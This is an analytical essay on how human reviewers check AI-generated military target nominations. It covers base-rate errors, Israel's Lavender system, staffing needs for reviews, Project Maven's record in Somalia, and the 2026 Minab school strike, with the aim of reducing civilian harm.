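Leaked US National Security Agency slides from June 2012, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), show the base-rate problem with real data. According to the slides, the agency searched about 55 million phones in Pakistan for ones whose owners travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda couriers. It tested the software on the phones of seven known couriers, leaving out each phone in turn, training the software on the other six, and checking whether it could find the missing one. At a setting that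 missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* works this out as about 99,000 false hits.

The agency then added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", which reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent. That would still mean about 4,400 false hits. For even half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, the data would have to include about 8,800 couriers. The true error rates may also have been higher. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the software.

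Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to someone who worked for Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to interview militants could easily look like a courier in phone data. The slides do not show that anyone used these scores to choose targets for strikes, and Popular Science warns that nobody outside the agency knew how it later changed or used the system.

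### Moving the cut-off

A force can reduce false nominations by raising the cut-off score for nomination. The table below applies three cut-offs to the same invented population. The middle row repeats the earlier example.

| Cut-off | Members flagged | Civilians flagged | Members nominated | Civilians nominated | Nominations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 3% | 19,000 | 29,400 | 39% |
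| Middle | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 14,000 | 1,960 | 88% |

Raising the cut-off from middle to high means 7,840 fewer civilians are nominated, but another 4,000 members are missed. In Wolf's sharper example, nominating only people who show every proxy makes 99 per cent of nominations right but misses half the members. A stricter profile misses more members because they do not all behave alike.

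Human Rights Watch cites reports that Israeli officers set Lavender's threshold. An officer needs estimates like those in the table to weigh this trade-off properly. A reviewer who knows the threshold and the results it produces can at least judge how sceptical to be. If the officer lowers the threshold on a day when the force wants more targets, he should tell the reviewers.

### Matching the name to a person

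A force may match a listed name to a person through a direct feature, such as a face, or a proxy, such as a phone. Human Rights Watch considers a phone an unreliable proxy for a person, especially in a war zone, where people may suddenly have to change devices or numbers.

Faces have problems of their own. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains that face-recognition software produces a confidence score and that its threshold involves the same trade-off between false matches and missed ones. Poor lighting, movement and awkward angles, which the Lieber Institute at West Point describes as common in Gaza, make false matches more likely. If software searches 200,000 people with a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, it will wrongly match about 200 of them. (Andersin gives 2,000, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

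She also cites a 2018 report that put the average "false recognition rate" of live face recognition by British police at 95 per cent. This presumably means that 95 per cent of the matches were wrong, since the police would probably not have used software that misidentified 95 of every 100 passers-by. Software can make few errors per face scanned and still get most of its matches wrong. Analysts watching the location can notice a wrong match if they have a recent photograph or know who else uses the phone, but the person who approved the classification weeks earlier usually can't.

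### Rereading the data or bringing in something new

Wolf describes two ways for a person to catch a false nomination. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at the nominated target and some of the data the system used, and asks whether the result looks right. An independent test applies information the system did not have. Wolf thinks it is unrealistic to expect a reviewer to reconstruct the whole calculation under wartime pressure.

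A plausibility test works when the mistake is visible in the data. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human watches the video, sees no weapon and catches the error. This can work even if the software analysed the same video, because people interpret images differently from software and can notice its mistakes.

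The fictional case from Airwars is more complicated. The nominee, Christo, is scored partly on social media posts that software has translated and classified as support for the opposing army. He has also made six calls to its members in two weeks and travelled near one of its bases three times. An analyst who spoke the dialect might find that the software had misread the posts. But if Christo was calling his brother and driving to work, the records would be accurate, and rereading them would not show that he had innocent reasons. Someone who knew the family might be able to explain the calls and journeys in one conversation.

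Suppose reviewers reread the phone data for all 27,800 nominations in the invented population. They cannot tell members from civilians, because the civilians were nominated for resembling members in that data, so they approve 95 per cent of each group. They therefore approve 17,100 members and 9,310 civilians, and the share of correct nominations stays at 65 per cent.

Now suppose they consult a source that the system never used, and this source supports membership for 80 per cent of the nominated members but only 10 per cent of the nominated civilians. They approve 14,400 members and 980 civilians, and they wrongly reject 3,600 members. About 94 per cent of the approvals are right. The increase from 65 to 94 per cent crosses the 80 per cent threshold that Schmitt and Schauss's inequality gave for the junior fighter in the earlier example.

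The 10 per cent must hold for civilians the system has already nominated, who are not typical civilians. An informant who suspects anyone seen with militants may be wrong about the same people as software that analyses contacts. Byun and Wilder (2026) find in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that the benefit of combining human and machine predictions depends largely on how their errors are correlated. When the machine tends to err where the human does not, a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement. Their work concerns forecasting in general, but the same logic applies to choosing a second source for a target file.

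New information can also be too narrow to help much. Sources reportedly said that reviewers of Lavender's nominations checked only that the person was a man. That check adds information, but it cannot reveal that a nominated man is a civilian.

Reviewers may also count the same evidence twice, once directly and once through the machine's recommendation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this error, called correlation neglect, in a person who treats a machine's recommendation as independent of evidence they have both used. In the model, a weak system whose evidence moderately overlaps with the person's can lead the person to make worse decisions than they would without it.

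In the invented example, a reviewer might see the nomination, reread the same call records and treat them as further evidence, as strong as the independent source. The reviewer would then feel about 94 per cent sure, although the true probability would still be 65 per cent.

### What each check requires

For a plausibility test, the reviewer needs the original messages, images and call records with their dates, and someone able to read the language. A summary written by the software that nominated the target may repeat that software's errors. It also helps to know which features raised the score most, but such explanations have limits. Wood and Rebera point out that a system can be understandable in principle and still have too many connections for anyone to examine in practice, and that parts of other systems may be beyond anyone's understanding.

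A plausible explanation can make a reviewer less careful. Amin and colleagues write in their survey of earlier research that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance on machine advice, and that some studies found they may increase it. Reviewers would probably do better to use an explanation to choose which source to open, and to decide only after opening it.

A reviewer who tests a nomination independently needs to know less about the calculation but needs a complete list of its inputs. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) observes that in many settings people do not clearly understand what information an algorithm has. A reviewer might therefore take an informant's report as confirmation without knowing that it had already raised the score. To prevent this, the list has to include the original sources behind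 any analyst's report in the system. A force can also study past decisions to see which outside sources were worth consulting. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a way to quantify the useful information that the human or the machine has left unused.

The published Israeli rules appear to require the plausibility test in every case and the independent test in some. The IDF says an analyst must independently examine a suggestion from Habsora, a tool that suggests buildings and other objects, in light of the sources behind it and, where relevant, additional information. It adds that a person's inclusion in Lavender's database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target.

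However, the IDF also says that these tools use intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed. An analyst who goes back only to that intelligence is carrying out a plausibility test, however thorough the review.

Sometimes a reviewer looks for outside information and finds nothing. If the search was unlikely to find anything whether or not the nominee was a member, the nomination is about as likely to be right as it was before the search. The reviewer should record in the file that the search found no support, so that the next officer does not mistake "independent sources checked" for confirmation.

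## Setting the time per target when nominations come in volume

Consulting an outside source takes at least a few minutes, but a reviewer with hundreds of names waiting may have only seconds for each. The law sets no minimum time. The best-known claim about reviews this short comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article that the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 3 April 2024.

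### The Lavender reports and the replies

Yuval Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who, according to The Washington Times (2024), had firsthand experience of using AI to choose people to kill. They told him that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and were not required to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked a name.

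One of the six said that people in that role often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the person was male. The officers reportedly knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

Other writers have since made some of these details sound firmer than they were. Abraham attributes the 20 seconds to one source, while a later article on +972 Magazine's site attributes them to "intelligence officers" in the plural. Abraham gives "as many as 37,000" as an upper limit, but Andersin writes of "at least 37,000" recommendations in the first six weeks. The Guardian's own story used the same six officers' accounts, so it does not independently confirm them.

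The Israeli military disputes this account. In its reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. It also said that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, and that Hamas systematically places both among civilians. It pointed to its rule that analysts must examine each target independently.

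Some of this is compatible with what the officers described. A database of suspected militants works as a target list if officers use it as one. The rule about independent examination forbids the practice the officers described, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether officers followed the rule in the autumn of 2023. The military's reply of April 2024 and the fuller description of its procedures that it published that June cannot establish what officers did the previous October.

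*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation published on 29 December 2024, added more anonymous testimony. In the NZ Herald's reprint, two people familiar with the operation say that the army used Habsora, the tool that suggests buildings, to refill its "target bank" quickly and keep the campaign going without interruption. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation describes Lavender as a program from 2020 that searched data to produce lists of potential Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. That is more than an ordinary database, so this account supports the six officers on this point.

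The Post also learned of an internal audit of the software that processed intercepted conversations. Hamas members often used "batikh", the Arabic word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the auditors found that the software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. An Arabic speaker might catch such a mistake by listening to the whole call, but probably not in 20 seconds.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that the initial reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote that cites only Dwoskin's investigation, and add that the controversy is outside the scope of their paper. Their explanation could be true even if officers did spend only 20 seconds on each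 name. A commander who accepts a 90 per cent chance that a name is right may for that reason let officers approve names in seconds. The footnote is a good reason to treat the reports of seconds-long decisions as unproven, but it does not refute them.

Outsiders can treat only a few facts as established. Israel has a tool called Lavender that combines intelligence on people it regards as militants, and its written rules require an analyst to examine each target. The 20-second reviews, the check of the target's sex, the 37,000 names and the 90 per cent accuracy figure all come from unnamed sources. Human Rights Watch concluded that four of the military's digital tools, including Lavender, use faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the evidence points to a concern with speed more than accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully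 judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

### What twenty seconds can verify

If the officers' account is right and the 20 seconds were the only human check, a reviewer reading at an ordinary speed could get through about 80 words. He could see that the entry had a name, a photograph and perhaps an age, and he could reject an obvious error such as a six-year-old, but he would not have time to open the call records or ask anyone who knows the family.

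Checking the target's sex can catch one kind of mistake. If a militant has given his old phone to his wife, the reviewer may notice that a woman is using it, but this check won't reveal that the militant gave it to his brother.

If the 10 per cent error rate means that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were civilians, and one in ten of those civilians was a woman, this check would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 civilian men on the list. The share of correct names would rise only from 90 per cent to about 91 per cent.

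A defender of the practice could answer that 90 per cent accuracy was already enough. Under Schmitt and Schauss's inequality, attacking the junior fighter in the earlier example required more than 80 per cent certainty, and few analysts working by hand could prove that they are right nine times in ten. On this argument, checking the sample served as verification in advance, and the officer only had to catch obvious errors. The argument is stronger than critics usually admit, because an attacker may rely on a method that has proved reliable.

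But the argument fails at the next step. Commanders can use a sample to estimate how many names on the list are wrong, but not to identify which ones. They would know that the list contained about 3,700 civilians and that nobody had tried to identify them. Even Schmitt and Schauss require feasible checks to continue while real doubt remains, and a one-in-ten chance that a man on the list is a civilian is real doubt. If reviewing his file for a few minutes could reduce that doubt, the attacker needs a reason not to review it.

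The 90 per cent figure also described the list only as it stood at the time of sampling. If officers later lowered the threshold to get more names, or displaced families changed phones, the figure no longer applied.

If the military's account is right, and an analyst checked each person's file against separate sources before the name reached the approving officer, 20 seconds can be enough for the officer's review. The officer must, however, be able to see what the analyst checked and when. The legally relevant time is the analyst's half hour plus the officer's 20 seconds.

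A short average may also hide some long reviews. If an officer clears 95 names in 10 seconds each and spends three and a half minutes on each of five doubtful ones, the average for the hundred is still 20 seconds. The average matters less than whether he was free to stop and investigate those five, and whether anything on his screen could have made him doubt them.

The officers describe a final check that mainly confirmed the target was a man, which is hard to reconcile with the military's account. An analyst who had properly examined a man's file would already have established his sex, so if that was the main thing left to check, it seems likely that nobody had done much checking earlier. The military's best reply would be that the officer was confirming who was using the phone that day, which is sensible even after a thorough review.

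Andersin explains why a short review may get worse as the list grows. A constant flow of recommendations creates a sense of urgency, and commanders may come to trust a complex system because they feel they have no time to check it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, also increases under time pressure. She concludes that decision-makers must take enough time to verify nominations, especially in densely populated areas, and that commanders need a better technical understanding of the systems they use.

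She accepts that face recognition can make identification more accurate in the right conditions. But her argument weakens one defence of the 20 seconds, that an experienced officer would have slowed down whenever something looked wrong. An officer under the pressure she describes may no longer notice when something does.

The army's records should also differ depending on which account is true. If analysts examined every name for even 20 minutes, the logs should contain thousands of hours of dated work, notes on the sources they opened, and a fair number of rejections. If officers approved names in 20 seconds with no earlier review, the logs should contain very little of this. Israel could support its account by letting an independent investigator read a random selection of files from October and November 2023.

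### How many people a longer review takes

One intelligence officer said that Lavender "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes, according to The Conversation. Arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many people a force would need to review that many names more slowly. If a force must review N names in D days, spends t hours on each, and has reviewers who work h hours a day, it needs this many reviewers:

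R = (N × t) / (D × h)

The table applies this to 37,000 names and eight-hour days. It is an illustration, because the army may have reviewed far fewer names than Lavender marked. The last column uses the six weeks that Andersin mentions and assumes that reviewers work every day.

| Time per name | Total work | Time for 50 reviewers | Reviewers needed for six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | half a day | 1 |
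| 2 minutes | 1,233 hours | 3 days | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | 31 days | 37 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 93 days | 111 |

One person could do all the 20-second reviews in six weeks. Spending 20 minutes on each name would take 60 times as much work, but 37 people could do it.

In practice a force would need more than 37 reviewers. Reviewers cannot concentrate for eight hours without a break. They need good Arabic and some knowledge of the area, and many of the names probably arrived in the first days of the war, when the same analysts had other urgent work. If these difficulties multiplied the requirement by five, the force would need 185 reviewers. That is a serious demand on a scarce group of specialists, but hard to call impossible for an army that was conducting thousands of air strikes.

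To estimate the benefit in the same way, assume again that 3,700 of the names are civilians, and that reviewers with 20 minutes per name would catch half of them. The force would then spend 12,333 hours to remove 1,850 civilians from the list, or less than seven hours for each. This somewhat understates the burden, because reviewers will also reject some real militants. Still, on Wolf's comparison of humanitarian benefit with military cost, spending less than one working day of an analyst's time per civilian looks like a precaution that the law would require.

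Hiring more reviewers helps only if the new ones are competent. If a force adds conscripts who cannot read the messages, each target will nominally get a 20-minute review, but the list will include as many civilians as before.

A force that cannot find more reviewers can approve fewer targets. Fifty people spending 20 minutes on each name can review 1,200 names a day. If the software nominates 3,000 a day, commanders can let the other 1,800 wait, raise the cut-off score, or leave out the lowest ranks, which the officers' 37,000 reportedly included. Some real fighters will survive for longer as a result. That is a military disadvantage, but commanders who set the pace themselves cannot simply treat the resulting hurry as beyond their control.

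The remaining option is to grade the review by risk. Suppose that 50 reviewers have ten days, or 4,000 hours. Divided equally, that gives each name about six and a half minutes, which is too long for the easy cases and too short for the hard ones. The force could divide the same hours differently:

| Group (invented example) | Names | Time per name | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent file with independent sources | 30,000 | 2 minutes | 1,000 hours |
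| Some independent support, but old or incomplete | 6,000 | 20 minutes | 2,000 hours |
| Software's nomination only, or conflicting information | 1,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

Grading works well if most files contain independent evidence. But if the officers' account is right, nearly all the names belonged in the bottom row, and grading would have saved hardly any time.

Rank should affect the grading too, perhaps in the opposite direction from what a staff would expect. The attacker must be more certain when the target is less valuable, so a courier with little evidence in his file may need a longer review than a brigade commander whom three sources have identified, even though the commander's death matters more to the operation.

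The main danger in grading is that the software's output determines the grade. A civilian misidentified with high confidence will have a high score and a file that looks complete, and so will get the two-minute review. A person should set the grading criteria and leave the score out of them.

The force should also fully review a random selection from the easiest group. Reviewing 300 names at 20 minutes each takes another 100 hours. If reviewers find no civilians among them, the force can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred in the whole group are civilians, provided that a full review would have identified any civilians in the selection. Up to 300 of the 30,000 could still be civilians. If reviewers find 30 civilians in the selection, the group probably contains about 3,000, and two minutes per name was too little time.

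### Whether the time that Maven saved went into checking

Software can also free up time for longer reviews by doing other work faster. The best-known figures come from Project Maven, the American military's programme for applying AI to drone video and other intelligence. It includes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of data on one screen.

Kahn and colleagues, citing earlier work by Probasco, write that units such as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the work of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with 20. They add that the time needed to target accurately fell by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 is also 100 times 20, both figures may describe the same saving.

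If the comparison is right, the 1,980 people no longer needed could work 15,840 hours in one eight-hour day, more than enough to spend 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names. A force with such software could hardly argue that it lacked the staff to check its nominations, unless it had sent those people home or given them other work.

The comparison does not show where the saving in staff came from. Much of a targeting cell's work is moving information between offices, copying coordinates and matching targets with aircraft. If Maven removed that work, each target may have received as much scrutiny as before. If the larger cell's 2,000 people included analysts who independently looked at the same building, some of the saving may have come from dropping those checks.

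"Comparable performance" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the 20 people produced as many targets, produced them as quickly, or identified them as accurately. A small team that matched the larger one's output and speed but made twice as many false identifications would succeed on the first two measures. To show that saved time went into checking, an army would have to publish how long people spent verifying each target before and after it adopted the system, and how many nominations they rejected.

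According to Kahn and colleagues, the American command reportedly used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped it strike thousands of targets in a short period. An army may reasonably want to use the time saved this way, but time spent on additional targets is not available for checking the existing ones.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

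Somalia offers a rare chance to compare civilian harm before and after targeting software arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars on 18 November 2026, examines American strikes there before and after December 2017, when Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

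Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. They cover strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces, and the death counts are minimums.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. Before Maven, Airwars recorded 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to the higher death rate per strike.

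The increase in the share of harmful strikes is also weaker evidence than it appears. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. The number of strikes certainly rose, but it is much less clear whether each strike became more dangerous to civilians.

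Even a clear increase would have at least one plausible cause besides Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened the rules there, which had required American forces to be nearly certain that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon moved approval away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. The Intercept's article also mentions wider use of private contractors.

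Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without new software. Oladipo reports a later surge, with 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term. Maven had been in Somalia for years by then, so its arrival cannot explain that surge. Political decisions probably drove much of the earlier surge too.

The counts of civilian casualties are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that U.S. Africa Command admitted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed by an air strike near El Buur in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of harm from the first half of 2019, with at least 18 civilians allegedly killed or wounded.

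The command's figure looks too low, but Airwars's figures may be inexact too. A comparison over time depends most on whether Airwars missed a similar share of deaths in both periods. If local reporting improved after 2017, part of the increase would reflect better counting.

Shabibi claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it did. He does not claim to have proved that it caused the deaths. He accepts that other factors contributed and that it is nearly impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures support his claim, but they cannot rule out that Maven prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more.

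Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

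Individual cases can show more about the software's role than totals. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat later said the men were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

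If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. Maven's detection rate for vehicles would not have helped the commander judge whether this one was hostile.

In another case, an American official said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes in Iraq. Airwars reports that the military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom the group identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not show whether the software, the person reviewing its output or the choice of weapon was at fault.

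If the Pentagon published which strikes used Maven, researchers could make a better comparison between strikes with and without it in the same country, in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to allow for the possibility that commanders used Maven mainly when a target was hard to identify, which would make Maven look more dangerous than it was.

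## Reviewing planned targets before an operation

In deliberate targeting, the attacker usually chooses the day of the strike. A naval headquarters or an ammunition depot will probably still be there tomorrow, so staff can normally take another day to check it at little loss. Very short reviews are therefore harder to justify for planned targets than for fleeting ones. However, the information behind a planned strike may be years old, as it was for the school in Minab. The American targeting database still listed the school as a military site when a US missile hit it on 28 February 2026.

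### From target file to approval

US forces plan such strikes under Joint Publication 3-60, their doctrine on joint targeting. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, lists the six phases of the doctrine's targeting cycle: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritisation, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. NATO's counterpart, AJP-3.9, divides the work similarly. Most of the checking of a target's status belongs in target development, before anyone assigns an aircraft or a ship.

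Suppose software proposes a harbour-front warehouse as a target, describing it as a store for naval missiles. An analyst then builds a file on what the building is, exactly where it stands, what it contributes to the enemy's operations, what destroying it would achieve, and who lives or works nearby. Software can collect the images and intercepted messages, measure the building and draft the description, but the analyst must still confirm that this particular warehouse stores missiles. Each building that the force intends to hit needs its own assessment, even if the harbour as a whole has a military use, because a naval harbour may also contain a clinic, family housing, or a corner that the navy sold years ago.

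Intelligence staff then vet the target, which means checking whether the information behind it is accurate. Ideally, they are not the people who wrote the file. Software can help by listing the sources, grouping reports that repeat the same original observation, and comparing images from different years.

The person vetting the file also needs to know when somebody last had good evidence of missiles in the warehouse, which can be hard to find out from a database. A record may show only the date of its last edit, which could have been a spelling correction. A report from last month may repeat an observation from 2017, and an analyst may have looked yesterday at a four-year-old satellite image. Software can extract all these dates, but a person has to decide which facts the target's status depends on and whether the evidence for them is recent enough.

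Next, commanders and lawyers validate the target by checking that an attack would comply with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's objectives. Software can draft much of this too. According to Military Times, Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who reviews such a draft has to check the facts it assumes as well as its reasoning, because even a sound argument for bombing a missile store fails if the warehouse now holds food instead.

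Staff also compare the target with a no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals and schools that the force must not attack. Software is well suited to comparing thousands of coordinates and repeating the comparison whenever the target list or the no-strike list changes. But a building's absence from the no-strike list proves little if nobody has surveyed its town for years. A person should therefore check the date of the no-strike list's last update for the area, and should treat any conflict between the two lists as a reason to stop.

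The commander who approves the target usually sees a summary. It should give the age of the oldest fact that the target's status depends on, and the approval should expire if the force does not strike within a set period. Shortly before launch, somebody needs to check whether anything has changed. For a fixed building, this may take only a few minutes with a recent image if the earlier work was sound.

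### How reliability declines with age

A simple calculation shows why old records are dangerous even if they were accurate when analysts made them. Let h be the share of listed military buildings that pass into civilian use each year, and t the number of years since anyone last confirmed a building's use. If h stays constant and no building returns to military use, the share that is still military is

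(1 − h)^t

Suppose, for illustration, that h, the share of military buildings that become civilian each year, is two per cent. After one year, 98 per cent of the buildings that were military at the start still are, but after ten years only about 82 per cent are. If analysts were originally right about 99 per cent of the buildings they listed as military, only about 81 per cent of those listed will still be military after ten years, though the screen may still show "high confidence" beside each one. A force that struck 1,000 such buildings without checking them again would hit about 190 civilian ones.

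The rate at which military buildings change use varies widely. A missile silo rarely becomes anything else, whereas an army may easily give up an office on the edge of a base. A force can estimate these rates in peacetime by re-examining a random sample of its old records. It can then set a maximum record age for each type of building, after which nobody may approve an attack without a new look. Each new look that confirms military use resets the record's age to zero.

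### What happened at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. According to Just Security, the site was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. It gained a fence and three public entrances, and its watchtowers were removed. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Military Times reports that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

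The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used this label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence.

The New York Times (2026) suggests that the entry may have been so old because the DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. President Trump then made the navy a top priority of the war, so the force was choosing many targets from a part of the database that had received relatively little attention. Planners could have foreseen this and rechecked the naval sites first.

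In September 2026 Bloomberg described the findings of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, citing officials who knew of them. The New Indian Express summarises Bloomberg's account. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

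Intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and confidence in the military label remained high throughout. CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

Five groups of reviewers are a weak safeguard if they all start from the same database entry and none looks for outside information, because they will probably all miss the error. If each group instead had an independent 50% chance of noticing it, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time.

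Imagery specialists were among the reviewers, which is odd because the sports field was visible in satellite images. They most likely looked at an old image or did not examine that building closely. A later Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, lists outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and over-reliance on AI among the causes that investigators found.

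### What staff expected Maven to do

CENTCOM used Maven to help prioritise targets, and some personnel reportedly expected it to detect stale or inconsistent information. Outlook India quotes a statement in which Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence. The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on Maven for a check it did not perform. Palantir's reply may answer the charge that its product malfunctioned, but it does not help the officers who relied on Maven. They needed to know which checks the software performed before they stopped doing them themselves. A force could prevent this misunderstanding with a one-page list of what the software does not check.

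According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff were waiting for software to warn them.

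Both accounts could be true if the alerts showed only that a record was old. In a database full of old records, staff may have seen so many alerts that they stopped reading them, while still expecting Maven to flag any record that newer evidence contradicted. But if an alert appeared on the Minab file and somebody dismissed it, the mistake is much harder to excuse, because that person knew the information needed checking and went ahead without checking it.

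Some commentators reject the focus on software. According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame" because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, had no inside knowledge of the strike but thought it looked like a targeting failure rather than an AI malfunction.

They are probably right about where the error began. The outdated label would have existed without Maven, and no published evidence shows that software independently selected the school. But the software may still have mattered, because without it the staff might have been unable to prepare so many targets in a few days, and might have attacked fewer and examined each for longer. Just Security also suggests that if Maven took in the DIA's labels without verifying them, it may have given an old error "a false aura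 of analytical confidence".

Military Times also cites Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. But object recognition was not the difficulty at Minab, or with the vehicle near Barisha.

### Where a check would have exposed the error

The table applies each step of the review to the school, using what journalists and investigators have reported about the site.

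| Step | Check on this target | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Compare each building with a current satellite image and a public map | Exposes the error: the fence, entrances and sports field were visible |
| Vetting | Find the date of the last confirmed military use and search other intelligence systems | Shows that the label is about ten years out of date, and may find the 2019 note |
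| Validation | Ask what evidence shows that the building is in military use now | Exposes the error only if somebody looks for that evidence |
| No-strike list | Compare the coordinates with the list and with maps of schools | Exposes the error if the list or a map includes the school |
| Approval | Ask how old the essential facts are, and have civilian-harm staff review the site | Probably sends the file back for a new image |
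| Before launch | Compare the aim point with the latest image | Exposes the error, with little time left to correct it |

The earliest and easiest opportunity to catch the error was during target development, where the process probably failed, according to Just Security. It writes that Joint Publication 3-60 and supporting doctrine require current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so officers may not simply accept a label inherited from a database. The 2019 note would have made the error easier to find, but reviewers could have found it without the note because the school was visible in commercial satellite images and appeared in open mapping data.

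The staff could have made the same comparison for every target on the list, so the check did not require knowing where to look. The American military could object that the school at Minab is easy to find in hindsight, and that the staff had only days to prepare more than 1,000 targets. But even at ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 21 people one eight-hour day, and software does much of this work well. A large base takes longer because it contains many buildings, but planners could have started with the records that were several years old.

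An attacker that delays at the start of a war may also lose surprise. But the force could have left this building off the opening list while checking it, and still struck the rest of the base. That would have weakened the attack significantly only if the school had been a very important military site, and the published accounts do not suggest that anyone thought it was.

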